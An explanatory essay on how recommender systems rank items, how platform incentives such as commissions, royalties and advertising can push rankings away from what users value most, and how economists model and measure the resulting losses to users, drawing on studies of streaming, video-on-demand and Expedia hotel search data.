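# Recommender systems, platform interests and user welfare when preferences are not fixed

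## What recommender systems optimise and how economists judge user welfare

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees on an online service, and in what order. The items may be songs, films, hotels, job adverts or posts by strangers. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on the duties of online platforms, the term covers any automated system that suggests information to users or sets its "relative order or prominence", so it includes search results as well as personalised feeds. Services use these systems because their catalogues are too large for anyone to browse unaided. In *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, a review of the economic research, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) note that Spotify and Apple Music offer over 100 million tracks. They also repeat a 2013 estimate that recommendations account for 75 per cent of what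 people watch on Netflix, though people would have found some of those titles anyway.

The platform is the business that runs the system. The user, or end-user, is the person who receives the recommendations, and a supplier is whoever offers an item, such as a seller, an artist, a hotel or a video creator. Most platforms are companies, and the ranking that earns a company the most may not be the one that serves the user best. Measuring how much the user loses requires knowing what would have served them best. This is hard to determine because people sometimes act against their own goals, and because a system they use every day can change what they want.

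### From past behaviour to a ranked list

Recommender systems start with records of behaviour. Spotify says it builds a "taste profile" from what each listener searches for, plays, skips and saves. Platforms use such behaviour, known as engagement, as a stand-in for value to the user. Other examples include clicks, likes and time spent.

A statistical model then predicts how the user would respond to items they have not yet tried. In a common method, collaborative filtering, the data form a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and the known ratings in the cells. Typically 1 to 5 per cent of the cells are filled, according to Calvano and colleagues. The algorithm describes each user by a short list of numbers and each item by another, and adjusts both until multiplying them together reproduces the known ratings as closely as possible. It then multiplies the lists in the same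 way to predict the missing ratings. If two listeners agree about most songs, the algorithm predicts that one will like the other's favourites.

Predictions alone do not make a ranking. The designers also need an objective function, the quantity that the system is to maximise. A public example comes from the social network X, which released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports. According to the documentation from X (2026), the model estimates the probability of fifteen different responses to each post, from liking it to reporting it, and combines them:

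score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

A post's score gives positive weight to likes and reposts and negative weight to blocks and reports. After some adjustments, such as keeping one author from filling the feed, the system sorts posts by score and shows the top ones.

The weights can change which post ranks first even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. Post A has a 20 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.1 per cent chance of a block, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25. Post B provokes arguments, and its chances are 5, 6 and 0.4 per cent, so it scores 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.45 and ranks first. If the platform cuts the weight on replies to 2, A scores 0.17 and B scores −0.03, so A ranks first.

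An objective function can draw on survey answers as well as behaviour. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks some viewers how well a video matches their interests. Meta's earlier rules of thumb for identifying matches had a precision of 48.3 per cent, so more than half of the videos they flagged were not matches. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2 per cent, and its output is now one of the inputs to the ranking.

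In the last steps, the system displays items and users react to them. Users are far more likely to click on items near the top of a list, partly because those are the items they see. Their clicks become data for the next round of predictions, creating a feedback loop. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) describes a user who accepts a popular product although a hundred others would have suited them better. The system counts this as evidence in the product's favour and recommends it more. Platforms can weaken the loop through exploration, which means showing some less obvious items to see how users react. For example, a music service might play jazz to a listener who has only been played pop, to find out whether they like it.

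*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) begins with an idealised recommender that has complete information about its users and is designed to benefit them. A list of numbers *u* describes each user, a list *c* describes each item, and their dot product *u·c* is exactly the value the user gets from the item. The best policy is then to show each user the item with the highest *u·c*, and ordering all items by that value gives the user-optimal ranking. This requires estimates that are free of error and hold for new items, and preferences that do not change. Boutilier and colleagues, who work at Google, acknowledge that none of these conditions holds in practice. The user-optimal ranking is still a useful benchmark, provided that somebody can say what "value to the user" means.

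### From choices to welfare

Economists usually infer what people value from what they choose. If a person picks X when Y was available, economists infer that the person regards X as at least as good as Y. Paul Samuelson introduced this method, called revealed preference, in 1938. It includes a consistency test, which requires that a person who chooses X over Y in one setting does not choose Y over X in another. When choices pass tests of this kind, an economist can use them to work out how the person ranks the options without asking the person anything.

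Economists use prices to express the ranking in money. Consumer surplus is the most a buyer would have paid for something minus the price they paid. Producer surplus is the price minus the cost of supply, and total surplus is the sum of the two.

Take a music service that also sells concert tickets, and a listener who will go to one concert this month. Both tickets cost £20. The service keeps a commission of £2 on concert A and £6 on concert B. (All the figures are made up.)

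| | Concert A | Concert B |
|---|---|---|
| Most the listener would pay | £30 | £26 |
| Price | £20 | £20 |
| Consumer surplus | £10 | £6 |
| Cost of supplying the seat | £14 | £8 |
| Producer surplus, including the service's commission | £6 | £12 |
| Total surplus | £16 | £18 |

The user-optimal ranking puts A first. If the service puts B first to earn the larger commission, and the listener buys it, the listener is £4 worse off and the service £4 better off. Ranking an item above one that the user would value more, because the platform gains from it, is called steering. Total surplus still rises by £2, because B is much cheaper to supply. An economist judging by efficiency, which counts everyone's gains equally, would therefore prefer B, while one judging only by user welfare would prefer A.

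Users pay nothing extra for many recommended items, such as the next song on a subscription service or a post in a feed, which is often free. What they give up is mostly time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) account for this by subtracting the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing from the value of each item. An hour of mildly pleasant videos can therefore leave a user worse off if they would otherwise have slept.

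Judging users' welfare from their choices takes two inferences, one from choice to preference and another from preference to welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) notes that philosophers and welfare economists frequently take the first for granted and often rely on the second, the view that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. Either inference can fail, since people may choose something they do not prefer on reflection, or may prefer, out of misinformation for instance, something that does them no good. Some empirical economists are therefore cautious about welfare. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix data to estimate how much engagement the company's recommender generates, but makes no precise claims about consumer welfare, on the ground that different mechanisms behind the same choices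 could have different implications for it.

### Two assumptions and four cases

Fletcher and colleagues, two economists and a computer scientist, are unusually explicit about their assumptions. They first assume that the platform's interests broadly match the user's, so that it tries to make the most relevant recommendations it can. They also assume that users have "well-defined and consistent preferences" and lack only the knowledge of the options to act on them. Later in the article they drop the first assumption and discuss commercial reasons for a platform to rank options differently. They never formally drop the second, but they concede that it may be false, since users may not know their own ranking of the options and recommendations may change it. They leave the consequences mostly open.

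The assumptions are independent of each other, so there are four combinations. A single music service can illustrate them all.

| | The listener's preferences are settled and consistent | The listener's preferences conflict, or the service has shaped them |
|---|---|---|
| **The service wants what is best for the listener** | It plays pop to a jazz lover by mistake | It reads long sessions with a distracting singer as satisfaction |
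| **The service has other interests** | It plays a song that earns it a commission ahead of a better match | It profits from the distraction, or from a taste that it has itself encouraged |

In the top left cell, only prediction can go wrong. Fletcher and colleagues use the word "bias" for any departure from the recommendation that would maximise the user's utility, and most of the biases they describe can arise without a bad motive. For example, a system has more data on popular and established songs, so it recommends them more than listeners' tastes warrant. The difficult questions are statistical. If a system recommends the month's biggest hit, it may be hard to tell whether it did so because the song is popular or because it suits the listener. Honest recommendations can also lead to higher prices. In simulations with honest recommendations and fixed tastes, Calvano and colleagues found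 that a recommender raised users' expected utility by as much as 6 per cent compared with unaided search, but that sellers responded by raising prices by up to 16 per cent. The benefits tended to outweigh the harm from higher prices.

A conflict of interest differs from a prediction error, even when both put the same song in the same place. More data and a better model should reduce error, but they don't remove a conflict. In the ticket example, the service could know the £30 and £26 figures exactly and still earn more by recommending B. Better prediction might even help it judge how far it can go before the listener leaves. Errors also tend to favour items the data cover well, while steering favours items that earn the platform more, so an investigator can check which pattern the recommendations follow. The feedback loop makes the two harder to tell apart. Fletcher and colleagues point out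 that a platform could favour its own products briefly and then stop, and an otherwise unbiased system would go on counting the extra sales as evidence of popularity.

Spotify offers a real example of the bottom left cell. It states that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence what it recommends. In its Discovery Mode, an artist or label marks a song as a priority, which makes the song more likely to appear in certain personalised sessions, and Spotify takes a commission on the resulting streams. The company says that it only recommends songs which listeners will very probably enjoy. That may well be true, but a song can meet this standard and still displace one that the listener would have enjoyed more. With settled tastes, there is no dispute about how to define the loss. It is the difference in value, judged by the listener's own preferences, between the actual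 ranking and the one the service would have produced without the commercial signal. The data needed to measure it may be very hard to get.

Whether people always have a prior ranking for a recommender system to predict is disputed. This problem is separate from a lack of information. Someone who has never heard Malian guitar music does not know whether they would like it, but their tastes may be settled, and a recommender can supply the missing information by playing them a few songs. Someone else may know both jazz and pop well, yet put jazz first when asked about "music worth hearing" and pop first when asked what to play next. More listening will not help, because this person is not missing any information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some researchers think people construct their overall preferences at the moment someone elicits them, under the influence of context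 and wording. If that is right for a given choice, there may be no prior ranking for the system to predict.

A listener who starts playing jazz after a month of jazz recommendations may have discovered an existing taste or acquired a new one. Only the second is a preference shift, a change in how a person values the same items with the same information. Behavioural data do not easily separate the two cases, because the service's logs could look identical in both.

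In the top right cell, a platform that aims only at its users' well-being can still harm them if it infers what they want from what they do, as Kleinberg and colleagues argue. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The listener stays longer when the singer comes on. In the paper's version, the platform gains from the longer session, for example through advertising. Even without that gain, a service designed only to please its listeners may play more of the singer, because long sessions look like approval. The hard question in this cell is which choices, or which answers to which questions, reflect what the listener wants. When tastes change over time, a further question is whether the system should serve "today's or tomorrow's"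 user, as Fletcher and colleagues put it.

Both problems occur together in the bottom right cell, and each makes the other harder to detect. Suppose the service pays lower royalties on a catalogue of anonymous background music and plays it to a listener for several months. At the start, the listener would have rated a session of their usual artists at 10 and the background music at 6. By the end, they rate the usual artists at 8 and the background music, now familiar, at 9. The service is steering the listener if we use the original ratings, under which the listener loses 4 points a session, but it is offering the user-optimal ranking if we use the later ones. An auditor who compared the playlist with the listener's current choices would find no conflict of interest, even though the conflict produced those choices.

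## Commercial reasons to rank against the user's interest

We assume for now that each user's tastes are fixed, so that one ranking would serve that user best. How far a platform departs from that ranking depends on how much it earns from each item and on how users and suppliers respond.

### When steering pays

Suppose a platform can put one of three items at the top of a user's list. In the invented figures below, the value to the user is what the item is worth to them minus the price they pay, and the margin is what the platform keeps after its own costs.

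| | Value to the user | Platform's margin | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Item A** | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| **Item B** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Item C** | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The platform ranks the items by a score:

score = user value + k × margin

The number k is the weight the platform gives to its own earnings. At k = 0 the ranking is user-optimal and A comes first. A scores 10 + k and B scores 8 + 4k, so B overtakes A once k exceeds 2/3. The user then loses 2 and the platform gains 3, so their combined gain rises from 11 to 12. As with the concert tickets, steering harms the user but is efficient. If k exceeds 3, C comes first. The user then gets only 5 and the combined gain drops to 10, less than the 11 from A, so the ranking is both bad for the user and inefficient. At k = 1 the score equals the combined gain, so a platform that ranked efficiently would still put B above A.

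Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, set out a similar rule that includes prices. Let v be what an item is worth to the user, p its price and c the cost of supplying it. A recommender that gives weight λ to the user's surplus and 1 − λ to the supplier's ranks items by λ(v − p) + (1 − λ)(p − c). If every item costs the same to supply, this produces the same order as v − αp, where α = 2 − 1/λ. With full weight on users, α is 1 and an item's full price counts against it. With equal weights, α is 0 and price doesn't affect the ranking, because a higher price only moves money from the user to the supplier. If suppliers count for more than users, α is negative and a higher price moves an item up the list. On these assumptions, a ranking by "relevance" that ignores price gives suppliers' profits the same weight as users' savings, even though it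 may sound neutral.

The platform also has to consider whether the user will stay. Suppose a user is worth 40 in future profit. If recommending B instead of A raises the chance of losing them by 5 percentage points, the expected cost is 2, which is less than the extra margin of 3, so steering is profitable. If the chance rises by 10 points, the expected cost is 4 and steering loses money. The break-even point is 7.5 points, or half that for a user worth 80. The threat of exit therefore limits steering most where users are valuable and quick to leave. It works only if users notice something wrong, and a user who gets an item worth 8 may not notice if they never see the one worth 10.

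### Why some items earn the platform more

Fletcher and colleagues list five reasons why a platform's interests may differ from its users'. The simplest, as in the concert example, is that some items earn the platform a higher commission. Hotel booking sites, for example, invite hotels to pay a larger share of their revenue for a higher position. Suppliers who know that commissions affect the ranking have a reason to outbid each other, and they may raise prices to recover the cost, so the user can end up with a worse match at a higher price.

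Lower costs have the same effect as higher commissions. *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias* (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2018) describes a 2014 deal in which Merlin, a coalition of independent record labels, accepted lower royalties from the online radio company Pandora in exchange for more plays. Pandora's effective royalty rate fell as it moved listeners towards Merlin's recordings and away from competing ones, and the company said openly that it could "steer" listeners in this way. According to *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007), when Netflix sent out DVDs by post, its recommender took account of stock and suggested another film if the one that best fitted a customer's tastes was unavailable. That saved Netflix money, but it may also have suited customers who didn't want to wait.

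A platform that sells its own products can keep the whole margin instead of a commission, which gives it a reason for self-preferencing. It may also have an advantage in designing those products. Fletcher and colleagues point out that the data behind a recommender help to predict what it will favour, and that outside suppliers usually cannot see these data. Netflix relied heavily on such data when it developed the series *House of Cards*. Viewers may well benefit from a series designed around their tastes, but competing studios, which lack these data, are at a disadvantage even if the ranking is fair.

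Less obviously, a platform that takes a percentage of its suppliers' sales can profit when they compete weakly, because it shares in what they earn from high prices. Fletcher and colleagues cite a field experiment on a video-on-demand service in which viewers became much less sensitive to a film's price when it appeared in one especially prominent slot. The most profitable film to put there was therefore not always the one that would have benefited viewers most.

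*The paradox of platform recommendations* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) models a case in which commercial motives affect whether a platform recommends anything at all. Two suppliers sell the same product, and some buyers find only one of the two product pages. If the platform shows these buyers the other page, the suppliers have to compete, which pushes the price down. But buyers also learn more about the product from the second page, and buyers who are surer of what they are getting will pay more, which pushes the price up. In mature mass markets, where buyers already know the product well, the effect of competition is larger, so recommendations help buyers, but the platform often has no incentive to make them. In new and niche markets, the effect of added information can be larger, and the platform may profit from recommendations that leave buyers worse off. Because the model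 assumes identical products, it leaves out the chance of finding one that fits better, which is probably the main reason to want recommendations in a niche market.

Sometimes the pressure comes from a supplier. A major label can demand favourable treatment from a music service if users would leave without its songs. Payment terms can also favour the label without an explicit ranking rule. Some streaming services guarantee the three major labels a minimum payment. Until that guarantee is used up, an extra major-label stream adds nothing to the service's costs, while an independent artist's stream adds to them. Fletcher and colleagues expect such guarantees to favour the majors at the margin. Yet Drugov and Jeon (2026), in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, cite research that found Spotify's playlists tilted towards independent labels. If both are right, other influences, such as cheaper independent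 music, must also affect the playlists.

The last of the five motives is strategic. A company with many services may prefer to recommend whatever keeps users within them, even if another firm supplies the item. Google's mobile search at one stage favoured pages stored on Google's own servers. Google explained that this let it be sure of their speed and quality, which users care about, but the practice also kept people inside Google's system. Amazon's preference for outside sellers who use its delivery service could likewise reflect concern for users or a wish to keep them within its services. It is impossible to tell from the ranking alone which explanation is right, and both may be.

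### Advertising and delayed gains

Advertising complicates these motives because a platform can also sell the prominence it allocates by ranking. If the free recommendations are very good, suppliers may feel less need to buy adverts. Fletcher and colleagues note that a platform might therefore make its recommendations worse to protect its advertising revenue. Part of the European Commission's case against Google Shopping was that Google had pushed rival price-comparison sites down its unpaid results, which drew attention to a box where it sold advertising.

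Platforms often have a reason to show relevant adverts, because they charge for each click and earn nothing from adverts that users ignore. They predict clicks with algorithms much like those in a recommender system, and an advertiser with a low predicted click rate has to pay more per click. This makes advertising expensive for new suppliers, who have no record of clicks. A new hotel that ranks low because the system has little data on it may have to pay more than an established competitor to move up the ranking.

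Fletcher and colleagues' list doesn't separate motives for immediate profit from motives for later profit. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) gives a longer classification that does. It starts from a benchmark of independent advice and adds fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it.

| | Objectives |
|---|---|
| **Immediate gain** | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more of the user's surplus; sponsored recommendations; creating space for adverts; learning users' preferences |
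| **Future gain** | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; making users or suppliers depend on the ecosystem; preserving the platform's position as a gateway |
| **Influence, welfare and integrity** | Persuasion on behalf of others; ideological or social influence; welfare and the public interest; safety and the integrity of the platform |

Most of the motives above fit in the first two rows. Commissions and own-brand sales bring in money straight away, while keeping users inside an ecosystem may cost money at first. An investigator who only checks whether high-margin items rank well could miss the second kind of motive. It is debatable which row preference learning belongs in, since much of what a platform gains from knowing its users presumably comes later.

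The prospect of future gains can lead a platform to help or harm users. A platform that wants to keep a user worth 40 has a reason to recommend A. But if it makes leaving harder, for instance because the user would lose their playlists and purchase history, the same steering might raise the chance of exit by only 5 points instead of 10, which would make it profitable. Some objectives in the third row may serve users directly. A marketplace that demotes a dangerous product that matches the user's taste departs from a ranking by predicted taste, but few people would call that steering.

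Even clear self-preferencing doesn't show what the platform is trying to achieve. In their paper on foreclosure, Franck and Peitz distinguish steering that weakens competitors from steering that extracts more money from users or suppliers. A platform can do either without favouring its own products. For instance, it can protect its position as the place where users shop by demoting suppliers who offer better terms elsewhere.

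### How far a platform will go

Economic models can show how much a platform will steer users when users and suppliers respond to the steering. In Hagiu and Jullien's first model, an intermediary knows which of two shops each customer prefers but sometimes sends customers to the other one first, which they call search diversion. Supermarkets do something similar when they put milk at the back of the store. Search diversion raises revenue per visit but reduces the number of visits.

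The trade-off is easiest to calculate in the version of the model in Hagiu and Jullien's *Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (2013). Users come to a platform for content worth u to them. With probability d, the platform first shows them an advert that is worth nothing to them. Looking at each item takes time and attention worth c to the user, and c differs between users. A user who looks for the content expects to gain u − (1 + d)c, and users for whom this is negative don't look. The platform earns 1 for each view of the content and r for each view of the advert, so it earns an average of 1 + rd from each user who looks.

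For a simple case, suppose that the costs of attention are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the platform doesn't already attract every possible user. The number of visitors is then proportional to 1/(1 + d), and so is the share of visitors who go on to look for the content. Profit is therefore proportional to:

(1 + rd) / (1 + d)²

If an advert earns four times as much as content, the platform profits most by diverting users half the time. Its profit is then 1.33, compared with 1 if it never diverts them and 1.25 if it always does. If the advert earns no more than twice as much as content, any diversion lowers profit. Hagiu and Jullien report that their main results also hold when the second item has some value to users, so the same reasoning applies to mediocre recommendations as well as adverts.

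In Bourreau and Gaudin's model, a subscription service buys music from two suppliers, pays a royalty for each play, and can compensate listeners for poor recommendations by charging less. Each listener has an ideal mix of the two catalogues and suffers a loss of t × (difference)² if the service provides a different mix, where t measures how much listeners mind the difference. If the royalties differ by Δ, the service raises the cheaper catalogue's share of each listener's music by Δ/(Δ + 2t), up to 100 per cent.

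Suppose that the ideal mix is worth 10 to every listener, that t is 4 and that the royalties differ by 2. Someone who would like an even split then gets 70 per cent of their music from the cheap catalogue. This mismatch lowers the service's value to them by 0.16, so the service cuts its price from 10 to 9.84 to keep them. It saves an average of 0.36 per listener in royalties, so its profit per listener rises by 0.20. The listener is no worse off than under honest recommendations at the full price, and those who already wanted mostly cheap music gain from the discount. In this model the combined gain of listeners and firms falls, because royalties only move money between firms, while the mismatch is a real loss. In the example of items A and B, by contrast, the user lost and the combined gain rose.

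Listeners can also search for music themselves, so the service has to keep the mismatch small enough that searching isn't worth the trouble. If searching reduces a listener's utility by 0.04 in the example, the shift towards the cheap catalogue falls from 20 percentage points to 10. A better search tool makes searching easier, which reduces how far the service can steer listeners.

So far the royalties have been fixed. If the suppliers set them, each has a reason to undercut the other so that the service will steer listeners to its catalogue. With the figures above, both royalties fall from 10 to 4. Because the royalties are equal, the service has no reason to favour either catalogue, and every listener gets their ideal mix. An auditor would find no bias in the recommendations, even though the threat of bias has moved money from the suppliers to the platform.

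### How suppliers respond

Whether steering harms users can also depend on how suppliers respond. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) distinguishes markets in which suppliers' and consumers' payoffs are "congruent" from those in which they conflict. If they are congruent, the supplier favoured by biased recommendations has an incentive to offer a better deal than its rival, and users can end up better off than with no bias. If they conflict, the favoured supplier offers a worse deal and bias harms users. According to the abstract of an earlier version, the favoured supplier invests more in the first case and charges higher prices in the second.

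Steering brings a supplier extra customers, which can change the quality it offers or the price it charges. Suppose that a website with 80 readers could improve its articles for a one-off cost of 100, and that the improvement would earn it an extra 1 per reader from advertising. The improvement would lose money. If a search engine steers 40 more readers to the site, the improvement becomes profitable, and those readers may get a better article than the one they would otherwise have seen. A shop that competes on price has the opposite incentive, because it can charge more if customers will arrive whatever the price.

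Steering can even lower prices. In the first of Hagiu and Jullien's models, an intermediary that sends people to shops they like less changes each shop's mix of customers, which can force the shop to cut its prices. For this reason, Franck and Peitz warn that an analysis that holds prices and entry fixed may reach the opposite conclusion from one that lets suppliers adapt. In the example with items A and B, the loss of 2 is only the immediate effect, and the eventual loss to users could be larger or zero.

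### How a brief push can last

Because of the feedback loop, a platform may need to steer only slightly and for a short time. Fletcher and colleagues warn that even a marginal adjustment can eventually decide which products succeed. For example, a shop might sell two brands of headphones, its own and a slightly better rival. It ranks them by total past sales, and the top brand gets 60 of each week's 100 buyers. At the start, the rival has 1,010 recorded sales and the shop's own brand has 1,000.

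Left alone, the system keeps the rival on top, and after 51 weeks the rival leads by 4,070 sales to 3,040. Suppose instead that the shop puts its own brand first for one week. Its brand then has 1,060 total sales to the rival's 1,050, so when the shop goes back to its usual rule, its brand stays first every week. After 50 more weeks, the shop's brand leads by 4,060 to 3,050. The shop's managers could truthfully tell an investigator that the ranking had depended only on sales for almost a year.

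Promoting the shop's own brand works so well here because the two brands started with almost equal sales. If the rival had been 200 sales ahead, the shop would have needed to keep its own brand on top for more than ten weeks, and buyers would have had longer to notice. The advantage would fade if the system explored enough or corrected its sales figures for each brand's position. Fletcher and colleagues cite a simulation in which products that a platform had favoured kept an advantage after the favouritism ended.

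Persistence can also reduce the risk that users leave, because a platform that steers them briefly deliberately risks annoying them only once, rather than every week. Later users who are disappointed by the headphones may blame the manufacturer or other customers' taste rather than the platform.

### Whether competition, reputation or subscriptions align interests

More competition does not always make platforms divert users less, although a platform that serves its users badly will sometimes lose them. Hagiu and Jullien (2013) compare a monopoly with two platforms that compete for users. If the platforms are close substitutes, both divert users less than the monopoly would, because even a little extra diversion sends many people to the rival. If the platforms differ moderately, they may divert users more than a monopoly, perhaps because new users are harder to attract and each platform concentrates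 on earning more from those it has. Platforms that differ greatly behave like separate monopolies. Competition for advertisers alone does not change the amount of diversion in the model, because each platform still chooses the amount that maximizes its combined profit with the advertiser.

Reputation can restrain a platform only if users know how much it steers them. Hagiu and Jullien assume that users do know, through reviews or word of mouth, and that the platform cannot change its policy after they join. If it can, the only stable outcome in the model is maximum diversion, because the platform always earns more by further diverting users who have already joined. These assumptions seriously limit how well the model applies to digital services, which can change a ranking overnight without telling anyone.

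Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested in a laboratory whether people can judge a recommender. Subjects chose from lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their estimated value to each subject, based on an earlier task that measured the subject's attitude to risk. The other also counted what each lottery would cost a platform to provide, and it led people to choose lotteries with lower expected payouts. After ten rounds with each algorithm, subjects could pay to raise their chances of getting the one they preferred for the last ten rounds. On average they were willing to pay for the better algorithm, but the amount hardly depended on how much they stood to gain from it.

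Schleef's subjects had tried two algorithms and knew it, whereas users of a real platform usually see only one. But those users have months of experience and can read what journalists and other users think, so reputation might work better outside the laboratory. The evidence from Pandora is not encouraging. Bourreau and Gaudin cite company testimony that Pandora experimented with how often it played music from particular labels, and that the changes had very little effect on how many hours people listened. Pandora could therefore steer listeners without losing much listening time. This doesn't show that steering hurts them badly. They may not have noticed the changes, or they may have noticed and not much minded, in which case the harm was small too.

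Subscriptions are a more promising answer, because a platform can charge more for better recommendations. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, the ability to charge for access reduces diversion whenever the most profitable fee is positive. They contrast the *New York Times*, which charged readers and carried moderate advertising, with the free and much more intrusive *Forbes* website. If the most profitable fee is negative, as when a platform attracts users with reward points, diversion increases.

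But a platform that charges for access tries to maximize the combined gain for itself and its users, which is the same as setting k = 1 in the earlier example. It would never choose item C, though it would still choose B over A, because it could cut the subscription by 2 to compensate the user and keep the extra 3 in margin. The user is then no worse off, provided they foresee the steering. If they expect A and pay accordingly, the platform can keep the 2 as well.

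A subscription service's incentive to bias its recommendations also depends on how it pays suppliers. The streaming service in Bourreau and Gaudin's model steers users because it pays for each play, whereas Netflix licenses shows for fixed fees. Drugov and Jeon show that fixed fees remove any immediate reason for bias. Once the licences and subscriptions are paid for, the platform earns the same whatever it recommends, and honest recommendations let it charge the most.

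Bias returns when the model has a second period. Viewers have fixed tastes but don't fully know them, and they learn from what the platform recommends. If more of them conclude that the platform's own shows suit them, the platform can manage better without an outside studio's shows and can negotiate a lower licence fee next time. Suppose the two catalogues are equally good, each suits half the viewers, and the platform's bargaining power gives it 80 per cent of the gains from a deal. The platform then recommends its own shows to two-thirds of viewers, so one viewer in six gets the wrong catalogue.

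The bias can also favour the outside studio. If the platform's own shows suit only 30 per cent of viewers, the platform recommends them to about 22 per cent. The outside catalogue is the stronger one in this case, and viewers who believe it suits them will pay more for next year's subscription. Viewers in the model expect the bias, so they pay less for the service in the first period. The platform would make more money if it could commit to honest recommendations, but viewers cannot observe the bias and so would have no reason to believe the promise.

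## Measuring what biased ranking costs users

Models can show when steering is profitable, but not how much users of a real service lose from it. To estimate that loss, economists usually keep the assumption of fixed tastes and start by estimating demand, meaning how many people would buy each item at a given price and position. They then calculate which ranking would give users the most consumer surplus and which would earn the platform the most, and compare users' surplus under the two.

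For example, suppose a service lists two films, and whichever comes first sells 30 copies while the other sells 20. (The figures are invented.)

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus per sale | £4 | £3 |
| Platform's margin per sale | £2 | £3 |

With A first, users get a surplus of £180 and the platform earns £120. With B first, users get £170 and the platform earns £130. The profit-maximising ranking therefore costs users £10, or 5.6 per cent of their surplus. The loss is modest because many people still find A when it is ranked second. If the film ranked second sold only 5 copies, the loss would be 18.5 per cent.

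The effect of position is hard to measure because platforms tend to put the most appealing items first, and those items would sell well in any position. The cleanest solution is for the platform to randomize the order for some users.

### An experiment with rented films

*Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a six-month experiment in 2013–14 with more than 600,000 households that used a large telecommunications company's video-on-demand service. The researchers added a menu called "Good Deals" to the TV screen and filled it with the service's 270 best-selling films, divided at random into six monthly groups of 45. Each household saw 15 of the month's films, randomly chosen and randomly ordered from left to right. Some households, chosen at random, saw the usual prices, while the others paid only what each film cost the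 company, which was 25 per cent less on average.

Films on the left are more prominent, and households were less sensitive to their prices. In the first two positions, the films sold 195 copies at the usual price and 183 at the discount. In the next six, they sold 394 and 501. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent price rise would reduce sales to premium subscribers by about 3 per cent in the less prominent positions and 2.3 per cent in the first two. For standard subscribers, the figures are 7.6 and 6.9 per cent. The difference in price sensitivity came from popular, highly rated and recent films, and it appeared mainly in the first four months. Households may have learned to judge the prominent films for themselves.

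In Zhang and colleagues' model, this can create a conflict of interest. The company gains most by giving the prominent position to a film with a fairly high cost and price, because buyers there mind the price less. Users gain most if a cheaper film goes there. If two films' costs both fall between the company's ideal and the users' ideal, the company prefers to give the position to the more expensive film, though users would be better off with the cheaper one there. This range widens as the gap in price sensitivity between positions grows.

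The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of 15 films and simulated sales with the films in different orders, at the usual prices. The order that maximised profit gave users 8.44 per cent less surplus on average than the order that was best for them. In the worst set, the loss was 28.7 per cent. Choosing the users' best order would have cost the company 7.17 per cent of its profit on average. An often-quoted figure of 8 per cent comes from *Welfare Properties of Recommender Systems*, a 2017 doctoral thesis that simulated seven recommenders with data on 300,000 users of a video-on-demand service. The setting and method are so similar that the thesis is almost certainly an earlier version of the same study, so the two figures should count as one finding.

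Few companies would follow either extreme, so Zhang and colleagues treated the gap as a bound on what users might lose in practice. They also found that users did no worse under the profit-maximising order than with lists of the best-selling, most-rated or highest-rated films, or with a recommender based on each household's favourite genre. A company that switched from a bestseller list to maximising profit might therefore get no complaints.

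The evidence on price sensitivity is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 8.44 per cent. The menu produced only 2,238 sales. The theoretical model also assumes that a 1 per cent price rise reduces sales by more than 1 per cent, but all the main estimates are below 1 per cent. If demand responded so weakly at every price, the area under the demand curve would be infinite, so any figure for consumer surplus needs an assumption about demand at very high prices. Zhang and colleagues report that low price sensitivity does not explain their result about bestseller lists.

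### Hotels and furniture

The travel site Expedia released data on hotel searches from November 2012 to June 2013. It had listed the hotels in random order in about 30 per cent of the searches that researchers typically use. In the best-known analysis, which Schleef summarises, Raluca Ursu (2018) found that a hotel's position affects whether people look at it, but not whether they book once they have looked. Ursu also estimated that ranking hotels by their value to users would make users better off than Expedia's own ranking did, but would reduce revenue in three of the four destinations studied.

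Later studies of the same data disagree about the size of the conflict. *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* (Compiani, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) finds that a ranking designed to maximise consumer surplus would have beaten Expedia's on both surplus and revenue, but that one designed to maximise revenue would substantially harm users. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022, revised March 2026) finds a smaller conflict. The table shows how three rankings would compare with a random order.

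| Ranking | Gain for each user who books | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **Expedia's own** | $2.15 | +1.4% |
| **Designed to maximise revenue** | $9.30 | +10.5% |
| **Designed to maximise user welfare** | $12.20 | +5.9% |

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about why position affects bookings. In Greminger's model, people do not know about a hotel until they scroll down to it. Hotels that are cheap or otherwise appealing gain the most bookings from a higher position, so a company seeking revenue also has a reason to move them up. In the earlier models, people know what is on the list, but inspecting hotels further down takes more effort. Greminger shows that a model of this kind underestimates how much bookings fall with position, and argues that it therefore exaggerates the conflict.

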